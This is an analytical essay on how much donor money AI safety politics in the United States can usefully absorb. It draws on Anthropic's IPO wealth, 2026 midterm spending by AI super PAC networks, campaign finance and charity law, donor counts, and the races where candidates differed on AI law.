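# How much money AI safety politics in the United States can usefully absorb

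## What it means for politics to absorb money

People spend money on American politics to affect who wins office and what the winners do. Until recently, very little of that money concerned artificial intelligence. In the 2026 midterm elections, groups backed by AI money advertised in dozens of congressional races, some supporting stricter rules for AI companies and others supporting lighter ones. Donors who care about AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, now often hear that politics could use far more of their money than it has so far. How much more depends on limits such as what the law allows, how many races are worth fighting and how many competent people there are to hire.

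### The wealth and the spending

Some of those donors have just become very rich. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which comes to $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Many employees have also made pledges, which the company matches with further shares. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic set aside more than 550 million shares to honour pledges that staff made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated the staff pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion, at roughly $95 a share, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. At $83 a share, those figures fall to about $20 billion and $46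 billion.

The AI industry, by comparison, spent roughly $79 million on the midterms across 68 House and Senate contests. That figure calls for some caution because it comes from a memo by two campaign groups, at least one of which wants a wealth tax, and Common Dreams quoted it without checking it. It is consistent with an earlier count in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), which put the two main AI networks above $37 million by 21 June. The founders' pledge is about 1,400 times the $79 million. *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, in The Straits Times, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei each sold over $280 million of shares the day after the listing. Before tax, either sale would have covered the industry's midterm spending more than three times.

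Most of the headline wealth can't go near an election, though. Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund and has ruled out using them for lobbying or political giving, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The staff pledges go to charitable causes, and a US charity, a 501(c)(3) in the language of the tax code, may do only limited lobbying and no election campaigning. The founders' 80% would face the same rule if it goes to charities in the legal sense. That leaves the fifth that the founders keep, some $28 billion at the listing price, plus whatever the staff have not pledged. (The founders' promises are also voluntary and revocable, a reservation in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* that most coverage left out.)

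The spending figures are annual or per election, so it is better to compare them with a yearly flow of money than with the total value of shares. Nan Ransohoff, who runs public-goods work at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the valuations of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. The Associated Press called her estimate napkin math, and it covers every cause, including malaria and animal welfare. But 1% of $37 billion would be $370 million, between four and five times what the industry spent on the midterms.

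The money will arrive in stages. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the schedule from the prospectus. Up to 316 million shares became eligible for sale on the first trading day. The largest single release, up to 3 billion shares, comes after the first-quarter results or on the 180th day, whichever is earlier. The 180th day falls in mid-May 2027. The founders may transfer up to 29% of their holdings from that point and most of the rest only towards November 2027. The first large sums therefore become available in a year without regular federal elections, which is one reason to ask separately what politics can use in such a year.

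### The channels and the two networks

A political donor can spend money in several ways. Gifts directly to a candidate's campaign, known as hard money, are the most useful to the candidate, but the law caps them and requires their disclosure. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Its advertising for or against a candidate counts as independent expenditure. An advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit and do some election work, and it need not publish its donors' names. A donor can also pay lobbyists to make the case to legislators and their staff between elections.

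Most of the AI money in 2026 went through two networks. Leading the Future, a super PAC with several affiliates, favors light rules set at the federal level. Its money comes mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. By June the Brockmans had given $25 million and donors tied to the venture firm $100 million, according to the Los Angeles Times. Scripps News also reports a total of $125 million, and found spending linked to the group in 36 House and Senate races. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* gives a higher total of more than $140 million by April, but that figure comes from the group and includes its affiliates.

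The other network wants stricter rules. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is at its centre. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, co-founded it. It works with three super PACs: Defending Our Values for Republican candidates, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and Public First PAC for both. On 30 June it announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

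Reports disagree about how much of this came from Anthropic. Scripps News put it at half of the $80 million, but that appears to mix figures from different dates. Anthropic announced a first gift of $20 million in February, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios at the end of June that the company had given nothing since. Its share of the $80 million was therefore at most a quarter. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, bringing its total to $40 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Adding the July gift to the June figure brings Public First Action's total to at least $100 million, with 40% or a little less from Anthropic.

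None of the $40 million could pay for campaign advertising. In Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company had barred the first gift from use in federal elections, and the terms of the July gift exclude federal, state and local candidates. The election money had to come from other donors, including Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million of his own, and several Anthropic employees, who together gave another $2.15 million in a single quarter. The restriction may limit election spending less than it appears to, though. A 501(c)(4) may not make electioneering its primary activity, which lawyers have usually taken to mean that electioneering must be less than half of its spending, so spending $40 million on public education legally allows it to spend more of other donors' money on elections.

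Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups with industry ties by late September. If that figure and the $79 million are both about right, less than half of what AI donors gave had reached a House or Senate race by the end of the campaign. Some of the rest, like Anthropic's gifts, was never meant for those races, and some may be reserved for 2028. This is weak evidence that a shortage of cash was not what limited spending.

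### Absorptive capacity

The absorptive capacity of a channel is the amount that donors can spend on it in a year before the next dollar does less good than it would in its best other use. Everything turns on that next dollar. Write v(x) for the good that a channel produces when donors spend x on it in a year. The slope of that curve, v′(x), is the marginal return: what one more dollar achieves once x has gone in. Write b for the funding bar, the least good per dollar that a donor will accept, which depends on what else the donor could fund. If returns fall as spending rises, the donor should keep going up to the amount x* at which

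v′(x*) = b

and then stop. A channel whose very first dollar falls short of b gets nothing. The annual ceiling for politics as a whole is the sum of these stopping points over all the channels:

annual ceiling = x₁* + x₂* + … + xₙ*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that money can go only to advertising or lobbying. Spending x million dollars produces v(x) = 600(1 − e^(−x/10)) arbitrary units of good through advertising, or v(x) = 300(1 − e^(−x/20)) through lobbying. The marginal returns per million dollars are 60e^(−x/10) for advertising and 15e^(−x/20) for lobbying, so lobbying starts at a quarter of advertising's return but declines at half the rate. If the bar is 3 units per million dollars, setting each marginal return equal to 3 gives x* = 10 ln 20, about $30 million, for advertising and x* = 20 ln 5, about $32 million, for lobbying.

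| | Advertising | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the first dollar | 60 | 15 |
| Spending at which the marginal return falls to 3 | $30m | $32m |
| Average return at that point | 19 | 7.5 |
| Average return at $100m | 6 | 3 |
| Marginal return at $100m | 0.003 | 0.1 |

The annual ceiling here is $62 million. Lobbying absorbs slightly more than advertising, even though the first dollar spent on it achieves only a quarter as much, because capacity depends on how slowly returns decline as well as where they start.

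Suppose a donor puts $200 million into politics, half into each channel. The total good is about 898 units, or 4.5 per dollar, which is above the bar, and a reviewer at the end of the year would probably call the programme a success. But the first $62 million, properly divided, would have produced 810 of those units. The other $138 million added 88, or about 0.6 per dollar, and would have produced 414 in the donor's best alternative. Most success stories about political money are about average returns, which can be high even when the marginal return is almost zero, because the average includes the early dollars.

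The ceiling also depends on the bar. In the example, halving the bar to 1.5 units per dollar raises the ceiling from $62 million to $83 million. This matters particularly for the Anthropic money, because a large amount of new giving would also use up good opportunities in other causes, and donors who can no longer find 3 units per dollar elsewhere should accept less from politics. It is hard to say how far the bar would fall. Kumar Garg, who matches funders with scientific projects at Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", and that applies to other causes as well as politics.

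The formula makes two simplifications that will cause trouble later. First, it assumes that returns fall from the first dollar, but an advertising campaign may achieve nothing until enough voters have seen it. In that case the stopping rule holds only past the threshold, and the donor also has to check that the whole sum was worth spending. Second, it adds up the channels as if they didn't affect each other and opponents didn't affect them. But a lobbyist may get a better hearing after allies have spent heavily in an election, and opponents' spending can raise or lower returns.

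### Why so little money?

This doesn't settle where the real curves lie, which people have long debated. The debate starts from how surprisingly little Americans spend on politics, given what governments control. Two well-known interpretations of that fact lead to opposite conclusions.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked in a 2019 post, "Too Much Dark Money in Almonds", why so little money goes into American politics. Candidates, parties, committees and small donors spent about $5 billion on the 2018 elections, while Americans spent $12 billion on almonds. The oil industry, which has strong political interests and about $500 billion in annual revenue, could have outspent everyone but didn't. Alexander's 2025 sequel describes an industry that did spend heavily. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, raised $260 million for 2024, compared with $87 million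 for the pro-Israel group AIPAC and $20 million for the real-estate group that usually comes next. It spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a critic of the industry, in California's Senate primary, and she finished third. The House of Representatives passed a bill the industry wanted, and both presidential candidates courted the industry. Alexander concludes that one or two billionaires willing to commit fully can distort national politics, and that a similarly determined group on the other side could stop them.

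Alexander concedes that nobody can show Porter would otherwise have won. The much-quoted figure that 85% of Fairshake's candidates won their primaries is also weak evidence of the group's influence, since it gave freely to incumbents who were going to win anyway. A larger problem is that the crypto example gives only the average effect of each dollar. Even if $260 million bought everything Alexander thinks it did, the first $60 million or so, including the attack on Porter, may have produced nearly all of those results.

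In "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder drew the opposite lesson from the same small sums. They reasoned that if contributions bought policy that cheaply, firms would give more until the bargain disappeared, and firms don't. Most campaign money came from individuals, giving rose with income, and campaign money had not grown appreciably as a share of the economy in a century. They concluded that giving is mostly a form of participation by people who care about politics and can afford it. They also reviewed earlier research on whether contributions change legislators' votes and found that only about one study in four supported the idea. In their own analysis, the relationship mostly vanished once they controlled for the leanings of legislators and their constituents.

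Their evidence predates the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which opened the way to super PACs, and mainly concerns donations to candidates and roll-call votes. Spending $10 million to attack an incumbent is different from giving a candidate a few thousand dollars. It could frighten other legislators out of introducing a bill at all, an effect that studies of roll-call votes would miss.

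If newly rich AI donors gave a large amount, Alexander's reading implies that v′(x) would stay above the bar until spending was many times its present level. Legislators would shift towards AI safety law roughly as fast as the money came in, at least until the other side matched it, and the annual ceiling could be billions of dollars. On the reading of Ansolabehere and his co-authors, the donors would give more simply because they are richer, the money would go largely to politicians who already agreed with them, and votes would barely change. Both readings predict a jump in giving, so record fundraising totals can't show which is right. Better evidence would be whether legislators take positions on AI safety that their party and district would not predict.

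A third possibility, which both readings rather neglect, is that political spending may be small because small sums have large effects. By Alexander's account, the threat of AIPAC's intervention keeps most politicians in line, so AIPAC rarely has to intervene. A group in that position gets a great deal of influence from its first tens of millions of dollars and very little from the next hundred million. Alexander's advice to his readers is somewhat similar. He calculates that if a thousand AI safety supporters each gave a candidate the $7,000 maximum, the candidate would have $7 million in hard money, "about as much as anyone can gather for anything". That is 0.025% of the fortune the Anthropic founders have not pledged, and the founders could not raise the money faster by writing larger cheques, because the cap applies to each donor.

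## Legal limits on which money can enter politics

The $7,000 cap applies to two elections, because an individual may give a federal candidate $3,500 per election and the primary and the general count separately, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the caps, adjusts this limit for inflation in odd-numbered years, so it will probably rise a little in 2027. The limits in the first five rows of this table come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The last three rows and the tax column are based on the Internal Revenue Code.

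| Recipient | Most an individual may give | Can the money support federal candidates? | Gift of shares that have risen in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election | Yes | Donor owes capital gains tax |
| Ordinary PAC, such as an employee PAC | $5,000 a year | Yes | Donor owes capital gains tax |
| State and local party committees | $10,000 a year combined | Yes | Donor owes capital gains tax |
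| National party committee | $44,300 a year, plus $132,900 for each special account | Yes, except the special accounts | Donor owes capital gains tax |
| Super PAC | No limit | Yes, without coordination | Donor owes capital gains tax |
| 501(c)(4) | No limit | Yes, but not as its main activity | No capital gains tax, no deduction |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | No limit | No | No capital gains tax, and a deduction |
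| Private foundation | No limit | No, and it may not lobby | As for a charity, with a tighter limit on the deduction |

### PACs, parties and state elections

An employee PAC, such as Anthropic's AnthroPAC, collects voluntary donations from a company's staff to give to candidates. Once it qualifies as a "multicandidate" PAC, it may give each candidate up to $5,000 per election, or $10,000 across a primary and a general. If a thousand employees gave AnthroPAC the maximum for two years, it would have $10 million and would need a thousand candidates to give it all away, nearly twice the number of seats in Congress. It could spend the remainder on independent advertising, but a super PAC can already do that with much larger donations.

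AnthroPAC is far from having that problem. It raised more than $275,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and split its gifts 55 to 45 between Republicans and Democrats, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*. OpenAI has no equivalent, and it says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told CNN that OpenAI wants to keep control of its political spending (Gold 2026, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*).

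Party committees can take more from each donor. Each party has three national committees with separate limits, so one person can give a party $132,900 a year for general use, or about $266,000 over a two-year cycle. The committees' special accounts can take about $1.9 million more per cycle, but only for conventions, headquarters buildings, and recounts and other legal proceedings.

Until 30 June 2026, federal law also limited what a party could spend in coordination with its candidates. The Supreme Court struck down that limit in *NRSC v. FEC*. The Court had upheld it in 2001, partly because a donor might otherwise use the party to pass a candidate more than the cap allows. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the new majority thought the remaining rules were enough. Gifts to candidates are still capped, donors and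 parties must still disclose, and a gift that a donor directs through the party to a particular candidate counts against the donor's cap for that candidate. National committees and the federal accounts of state parties may now spend without limit in coordination with a candidate, according to Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026).

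Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* notes that the ruling changes how parties may use money but not how much donors may give them. This limits the ruling's effect on absorptive capacity. Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect parties to become more attractive to donors and joint fundraising committees to become more popular. These committees let a donor write one large cheque, then divide the money among candidates and parties within the cap for each.

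If a hundred donors gave the maximum to one party's three committees for two years, they would supply about $27 million, and the party could now spend all of it in coordination with its candidates. But AI safety donors couldn't direct the money to the candidates who support their cause. Astral Codex Ten argues that partisan groups have little effect on what their candidates believe, because they mostly want those candidates to win. In addition, the limit that the ruling removed applied to general elections, while the best-known AI fight of 2026 was a primary. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost that primary in June. So the ruling probably adds little to the amount AI safety donors can usefully spend, though it adds a good deal for donors who simply favour a party.

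State elections have their own rules, which can be looser than federal law, which forbids companies to give to federal candidates or parties. Anthropic gave $900,000 of company money to California Democratic committees and turnout groups just before the November election, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which relays a New York Post report. Anthropic employees also gave over $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and committees while legislators there weighed AI safety rules (Beale, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, 2026).

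### Why charitable wealth stays out of elections

Charities can't campaign in elections, and the ban still applies to their money after they grant it to other groups. If an Anthropic employee moves shares into a donor-advised fund, a charity owns the shares and the employee can only recommend grants. The employee can't take the shares back, and the charity can't send them to a campaign or a super PAC. The charity may support a 501(c)(4) only for charitable purposes, and it must monitor how the group uses the grant. Most of the pledged AI wealth therefore can't reach elections once the donors have handed it over, though shares that a founder has only promised could still go to a super PAC.

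Charitable money can do some lobbying. The law's default test is vague, allowing lobbying that forms no "substantial part" of a charity's activities, but most public charities can choose a numerical ceiling instead under section 501(h). Section 4911 sets the ceiling at 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its mission in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million. For a charity that spends s dollars, where s is above $1.5 million, the ceiling is

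L(s) = $225,000 + 0.05 × (s − $1,500,000), but never more than $1,000,000

A charity reaches the maximum lobbying allowance at $17 million of annual spending. It may spend no more than a quarter of its allowance on urging the public to contact legislators. The scale favours small organisations. Between them, 34 independent charities spending $500,000 each could spend $3.4 million on lobbying, more than three times as much as one charity with the same total budget. The law treats closely affiliated groups as one, which makes it harder to exploit this by founding 34 charities.

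The ceiling is less severe in practice because lobbying has a narrow legal meaning, roughly an attempt to influence specific legislation. It doesn't include nonpartisan research, testimony that a committee requests in writing, or talking to an agency about its regulations. A charity could therefore spend $50 million a year on AI policy without lobbying. A private foundation can do much of the same work. It can't choose the 501(h) ceiling and would pay a penalty tax on its own lobbying, but it may give general support to public charities that lobby.

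AI donors also have a tax reason to favour charities, because most of their wealth is in shares. Under section 84 of the tax code, a donor who gives appreciated shares to a campaign or super PAC owes capital gains tax as if they had sold them. Giving the shares to a 501(c)(4) doesn't trigger this tax, but it earns no deduction. Transformer corrected the first version of *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* on this point.

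A donor in the top federal bracket who sells shares that cost almost nothing keeps about 76 cents per dollar after tax at 23.8%. For a donor who would otherwise sell, giving a dollar of those shares to a 501(c)(4) therefore costs about 76 cents. Giving it to a charity costs about 41 cents, because the deduction saves roughly another 35 cents, within annual limits. Giving it to a super PAC costs the full dollar. State income tax can widen these gaps. A 501(c)(4) that spends on elections loses part of its advantage, because section 527 taxes its investment gains, up to the amount of that spending, at 21%. Employees who paid income tax on their shares when they received them also have smaller gains, so donating the shares avoids less tax.

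Anthropic's matching programme may give staff a much stronger reason to choose charity over politics. Published accounts of the programme mention gifts to charity but not to advocacy groups, which suggests, but does not confirm, that gifts to a 501(c)(4) are unmatched. On TechCrunch's estimates, the company adds about $2.30 for every dollar that staff pledge. If political gifts are unmatched, an employee would have to believe that a dollar does more than three times as much good in politics as in charity to prefer the political gift, even before counting the tax difference. Employees can mostly no longer make this choice for shares they pledged before the September cut-off.

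### Counting donors

No federal law limits how many candidates one person may support, since the Supreme Court struck down the overall cap in *McCutcheon v. FEC* in 2014. The most hard money that a group of donors can supply in a two-year cycle is therefore

hard money = willing donors × $7,000 × suitable candidates

Alexander's figure of $7 million is the total if a thousand donors each give one candidate the $7,000 maximum. Public First supported 17 congressional candidates in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. If the thousand donors gave the maximum to all 17, each would give $119,000, for a total of $119 million.

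| Willing donors | Candidates each supports | Total over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 | $1.0m |
| 70 | 17 | $8.3m |
| 500 | 10 | $35m |
| 1,000 | 1 | $7m |
| 1,000 | 17 | $119m |

These totals overstate how much money candidates can use in contested primaries. A candidate may spend only the first $3,500 from each donor on the primary and, after losing it, must generally return the money given for the general election. In a race like Bores's, Alexander's thousand donors would have supplied $3.5 million for the primary. The other $3.5 million would have made the fundraising total look stronger, but the campaign couldn't have spent it on the primary.

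Wealth matters only until a donor can afford the maximum for every suitable candidate. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, is worth an estimated $15.5 billion. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found in the filings that his wife, Michelle Valentine, made more than half a dozen maximum gifts in April 2026, the month she began donating to Republicans. Her cap for each of those candidates was the same as a junior engineer's. It is a crime for a billionaire to get around the cap by giving friends money to donate. Enforcement is weak at present, and Shultz notes that four of the FEC's six seats are vacant and that it barely investigates anything. But the Justice Department can still prosecute, and few AI safety donors would want to take that risk.

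The number of willing donors is also smaller than the number of rich people who care about AI. Only US citizens and permanent residents may give, which excludes many foreign researchers, and donations are public. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a post for AI safety donors based on conversations with people who know government hiring, estimates that giving Democrats more than $10,000 currently makes it about 20% harder to get a civil service job. The standard can be much harsher for political appointments. In one case the post describes, a candidate lost a fairly important position over an old $25 gift to Hillary Clinton. This evidence consists of one person's estimates and some second-hand stories. The author still thinks most technical researchers should feel free to donate and that mainly those best suited to government should hold back, but suggests that donors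 specialise in one party. Following that advice means supporting fewer candidates, which lowers the last term in the formula.

Transformer counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, in FEC records to the end of March 2026. Donors gave an average of over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. The median donor gave $6,500, close to the maximum for one candidate, and the three largest donors gave almost a third of the total. Bores received $186,000 and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, received more than $110,000. OpenAI employees gave just over $300,000 in 162 donations. The Center for Political Accountability (2026) cites a later Transformer figure of about $220,000 from OpenAI staff to Bores, Wiener and others, which may cover fewer recipients.

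The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, reports that Anthropic staff gave about $1.6 million in the following quarter, April to June, including gifts to both campaigns and outside groups. One researcher, Daniel Ziegler, gave $500,000 of that to DREAM NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores. The total seems to omit Dario Amodei's $1 million, because the Democratic share is only about $600,000 without Ziegler's gift and the other shares are smaller. For OpenAI, the outlet lists about $71,000 in individual contributions and, separately, $225,000 to political committees. Excluding Ziegler's gift and adding the rest to Transformer's totals gives an upper bound of about $2 million in hard money from Anthropic staff by the end of June, and under $400,000 from OpenAI staff.

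These counts leave out people at AI safety nonprofits and grantmakers, some of whom also gave to Bores and Wiener. The hard money from the two companies is no more than about 2% of the at least $117 million that the two AI networks together spent on the midterms. The caps only partly explain this small share. If Anthropic's roughly 70 donors had each given the maximum to 17 candidates, they would have given more than nine times what they had given by March.

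### What a hard dollar is worth

The small total would matter less if a hard dollar were worth several super PAC dollars, as campaign professionals often claim. Their main reason is that a campaign can hire organisers, hold events and choose its own message, while a super PAC has to guess what would help. Brendan Steinhauser, who has worked for both and now runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer that an outside group's mistake "can backfire, because you don't have control over it". Opponents can also attack a candidate for having super PAC support, as Bores's opponents did when they used Public First's money to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires. Candidates also pay less than super PACs for the same airtime.

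Hard money has uses beyond the donor's chosen race. A legislator in a safe seat can pass it to colleagues or the party, earning goodwill that may later help them win a leadership position. Alexander mentions this when explaining why politicians who can't lose still seek donations. For a donor who wants an elected ally to become an effective champion, a hard money contribution may be worth more than another week of advertising.

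Early gifts also have the advantage of becoming public sooner. Eric Neyman, who advises AI safety donors on political giving, estimated in December 2025 that a gift to Bores that month would do about 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety charity, or about 10 times as much for donors concerned only with preventing an AI takeover. He thought a gift made from January onward would be worth almost half as much, because it wouldn't become public until April. Much of the value lay in showing strength while other politicians and groups were still deciding whom to support.

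Neyman's figure of 25 compares giving to Bores with giving to charities, not hard money with super PAC money, and it depends heavily on how much good Bores would have done in Congress. His estimate for late gifts is more useful here. If a January dollar to the campaign is worth about half a December one, and a super PAC has to pay twice as much for the same advertising, the December dollar is worth about four super PAC dollars and the January dollar about two. The doubled advertising price is an assumption, and the calculation ignores the other benefits of control. It also ignores what super PACs do better, such as moving money late to whichever race has become close, or running attacks that a candidate would rather not sign. Saying that a hard dollar is worth "several" super PAC dollars therefore seems fair for early money in a contested primary and generous for money that arrives in the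 last weeks.

Even if a dollar of hard money is worth four dollars of super PAC spending, the $186,000 that Anthropic staff had given Bores by March was worth only about $750,000, against the $8 million that Leading the Future spent to defeat him. Matching that $8 million would have taken $2 million in hard money for the primary, or 571 people giving the $3,500 maximum. Ziegler alone gave DREAM NYC $500,000, as much as 143 people giving the primary maximum. This is one reason wealthy donors without many colleagues to give alongside them turn to super PACs.

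The most promising way to raise the total is to find more donors. Five hundred people giving to ten candidates each would supply $35 million over a cycle, worth perhaps $70 million to $140 million of super PAC spending at the same ratios, if the candidates could use that much. Each donor would need $70,000 in after-tax cash, which many more Anthropic employees will have once they can sell their shares in 2027. They could start giving for the 2028 primaries in that year, when an early signal is most useful. Whether they do will depend more on someone persuading a few hundred people to make publicly disclosed donations than on the founders' billions.

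## How many races and legislators matter

Public First backed only 17 candidates for Congress in 2026. A bigger budget would have let it back more, but the extra money would have done much good only in close races where money could change the result and the result mattered to AI legislation.

### From 470 seats to a short list

Voters filled 470 seats in Congress in 2026, 435 in the House and 35 in the Senate. This count can first be narrowed to the general elections that a forecaster thought either party could win. In the final week, the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan newsletter, favoured Democrats in 220 House seats, called 17 toss-ups and listed another 30 as competitive but leaning Republican, according to KJZZ's *These are the House races to watch in the 2026 midterm election* (2026). Sabato's Crystal Ball, a forecaster at the University of Virginia, rated five Senate races as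 toss-ups on 20 October (Kondik 2026, in *The House*). That makes 22 toss-ups across both chambers, or 52 races if the House seats that leaned Republican are included.

Forecasters mostly agreed with each other, which supports the narrow count. *12 House Races That Forecasters See Going Different Ways* (Arrieta-Kenna, 2026) compared ten forecasters and found only a dozen districts where they disagreed about the favourite. But the favourite can still lose a leaning seat. Crystal Ball rated South Carolina's Senate race as leaning Republican in the last week (UA.News, *Sabato’s Crystal Ball shifts ratings of 16 races toward Democrats*), and the Republican lost. Donors also have to choose well before the final ratings. In May, Cook had 16 toss-ups and 16 leaning seats (Bloomberg Government, *Control of US House Hinges on Historically Low Number of Seats*, 2026), and Crystal Ball changed nearly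 50 ratings in October.

General-election ratings don't cover the primaries that effectively decide safe seats, where one party nearly always wins. These primaries are most open when the incumbent retires, as a record number did in 2026. In the primary for the Texas seat that Michael McCaul is leaving, for example, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won the nomination, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

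Forecasters seldom rate primaries, but tech spending gives a rough count of the close ones. The writer Molly White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted 44 competitive contests in which crypto or AI super PACs had spent money. Her *Election results* page lists 16 competitive general elections with such money, which leaves about 28 close primaries. Some of those included a sitting member, and the count leaves out primaries without tech money. Adding these 28 primaries to the general elections gives 50 to 80 races.

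The last cut keeps only races whose candidates differed on AI law. The groups' own spending is the best available guide to that. A strict rule would count a race if AI groups with opposing aims took different sides, or if one candidate had written a state AI law. Six races pass:

- New York's 12th district, although the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.
- Florida's 25th, where the two networks had backed the eventual opponents in their primaries.
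- North Carolina's 1st and Montana's 1st, where Leading the Future supported the Republican and the Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that wants stronger rules, spent against them.
- Colorado's 8th, where Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's AI law, unseated a Republican.
- The San Francisco seat that Scott Wiener won.

A generous rule would also count everyone else Public First backed and a few races such as South Carolina's, for a total of about 20. Allowing for races where the candidates differed but no group spent money to exploit the difference might bring the total to 25.

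| Cut | Races left |
|---|---|
| All House and Senate seats on the ballot | 470 |
| General elections that either party could win | 22 to 52 |
| With close primaries added | 50 to 80 |
| Candidates differed on AI law | 6 to 25 |

For someone who thinks one party is much better on AI, every close general election matters, because the majority party chooses the committee chairs. But the parties already spend enormous sums in those races. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, spent more than $558 million and lost its five most expensive races, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. All the AI super PACs together spent about a seventh as much, so their money would probably have changed little in a fight over the majority.

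Counting every race in which AI came up would also make the list longer. Democrats ran advertisements against tech companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor count in Truthdig's *AI's No-Good, Very Bad Election*. But a candidate who opposes a local data centre may have no view on safety testing for advanced models. Many of these candidates will be easier to persuade to support AI safety law than their opponents would have been, but that is more a reason to lobby them after the election than to fund their campaigns.

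### What the networks spent and won

Published totals for AI spending differ by tens of millions of dollars because they measure different things. The $79 million total is White's count of AI super PACs' independent expenditure in federal races up to 3 November. CNBC counted about $78.5 million using filings to 20 October, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Spending continued after 20 October, so the two counts must include slightly different groups. Bloomberg's figures, carried by NDTV Profit, are more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, or $117 million together. The Public First figure comes from the group itself.

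| | Groups wanting stricter rules | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's total | $63m (Public First only) | $54m |
| CNBC: federal primaries | $32.1m | $26m |
| CNBC: federal general elections | $6.9m | $8m |
| Share of CNBC's figures in primaries | 82% | 76% |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 (Public First only) | 41 of 48 |

CNBC's figures for the two sides add up to $73 million, which is $44 million less than Bloomberg's. Part of the gap is money spent outside federal races, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on the election for governor of Florida. Another part is transfers between committees. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing TechCrunch, says Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. These examples explain only about $5 million of the gap, and the rest is probably issue advertising,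 polling, staff and other transfers. The $79 million figure is the better measure of spending to influence congressional elections, while $117 million is closer to what the two networks cost their donors.

Both sides spent mostly on primaries. CNBC puts the overall share at 74%, slightly below either figure in the table because its total includes $5.5 million that the breakdown doesn't assign. Using federal filings and independent ratings, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into general elections by then, 31% of it into competitive races, according to HR NEWS's (2026) account of Sledge's analysis. The other $5.1 million went to races with a clear favourite.

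White sorted the contests that attracted crypto or AI money and found that 61% were safe bets. Those received only 18% of the money, while competitive contests received 72%. She thinks the groups fund safe bets to reward loyalty and improve their win rates.

### Why a win rate does not measure effect

Leading the Future's 41 wins out of 48 look far better than Public First's 10 out of 17. Two of the 48 races were still undecided on 7 November, so the final number may reach 43. But the effect of the money is the change it made to each candidate's chance of winning, added up over all the candidates:

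effect = Σ (chance of winning with the money − chance without it)

A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance should expect 42 wins even if it spends nothing. A group that picked its candidates this way might therefore win 41 of 48 races without having any effect. Public First's lower rate may only mean that it took on harder races.

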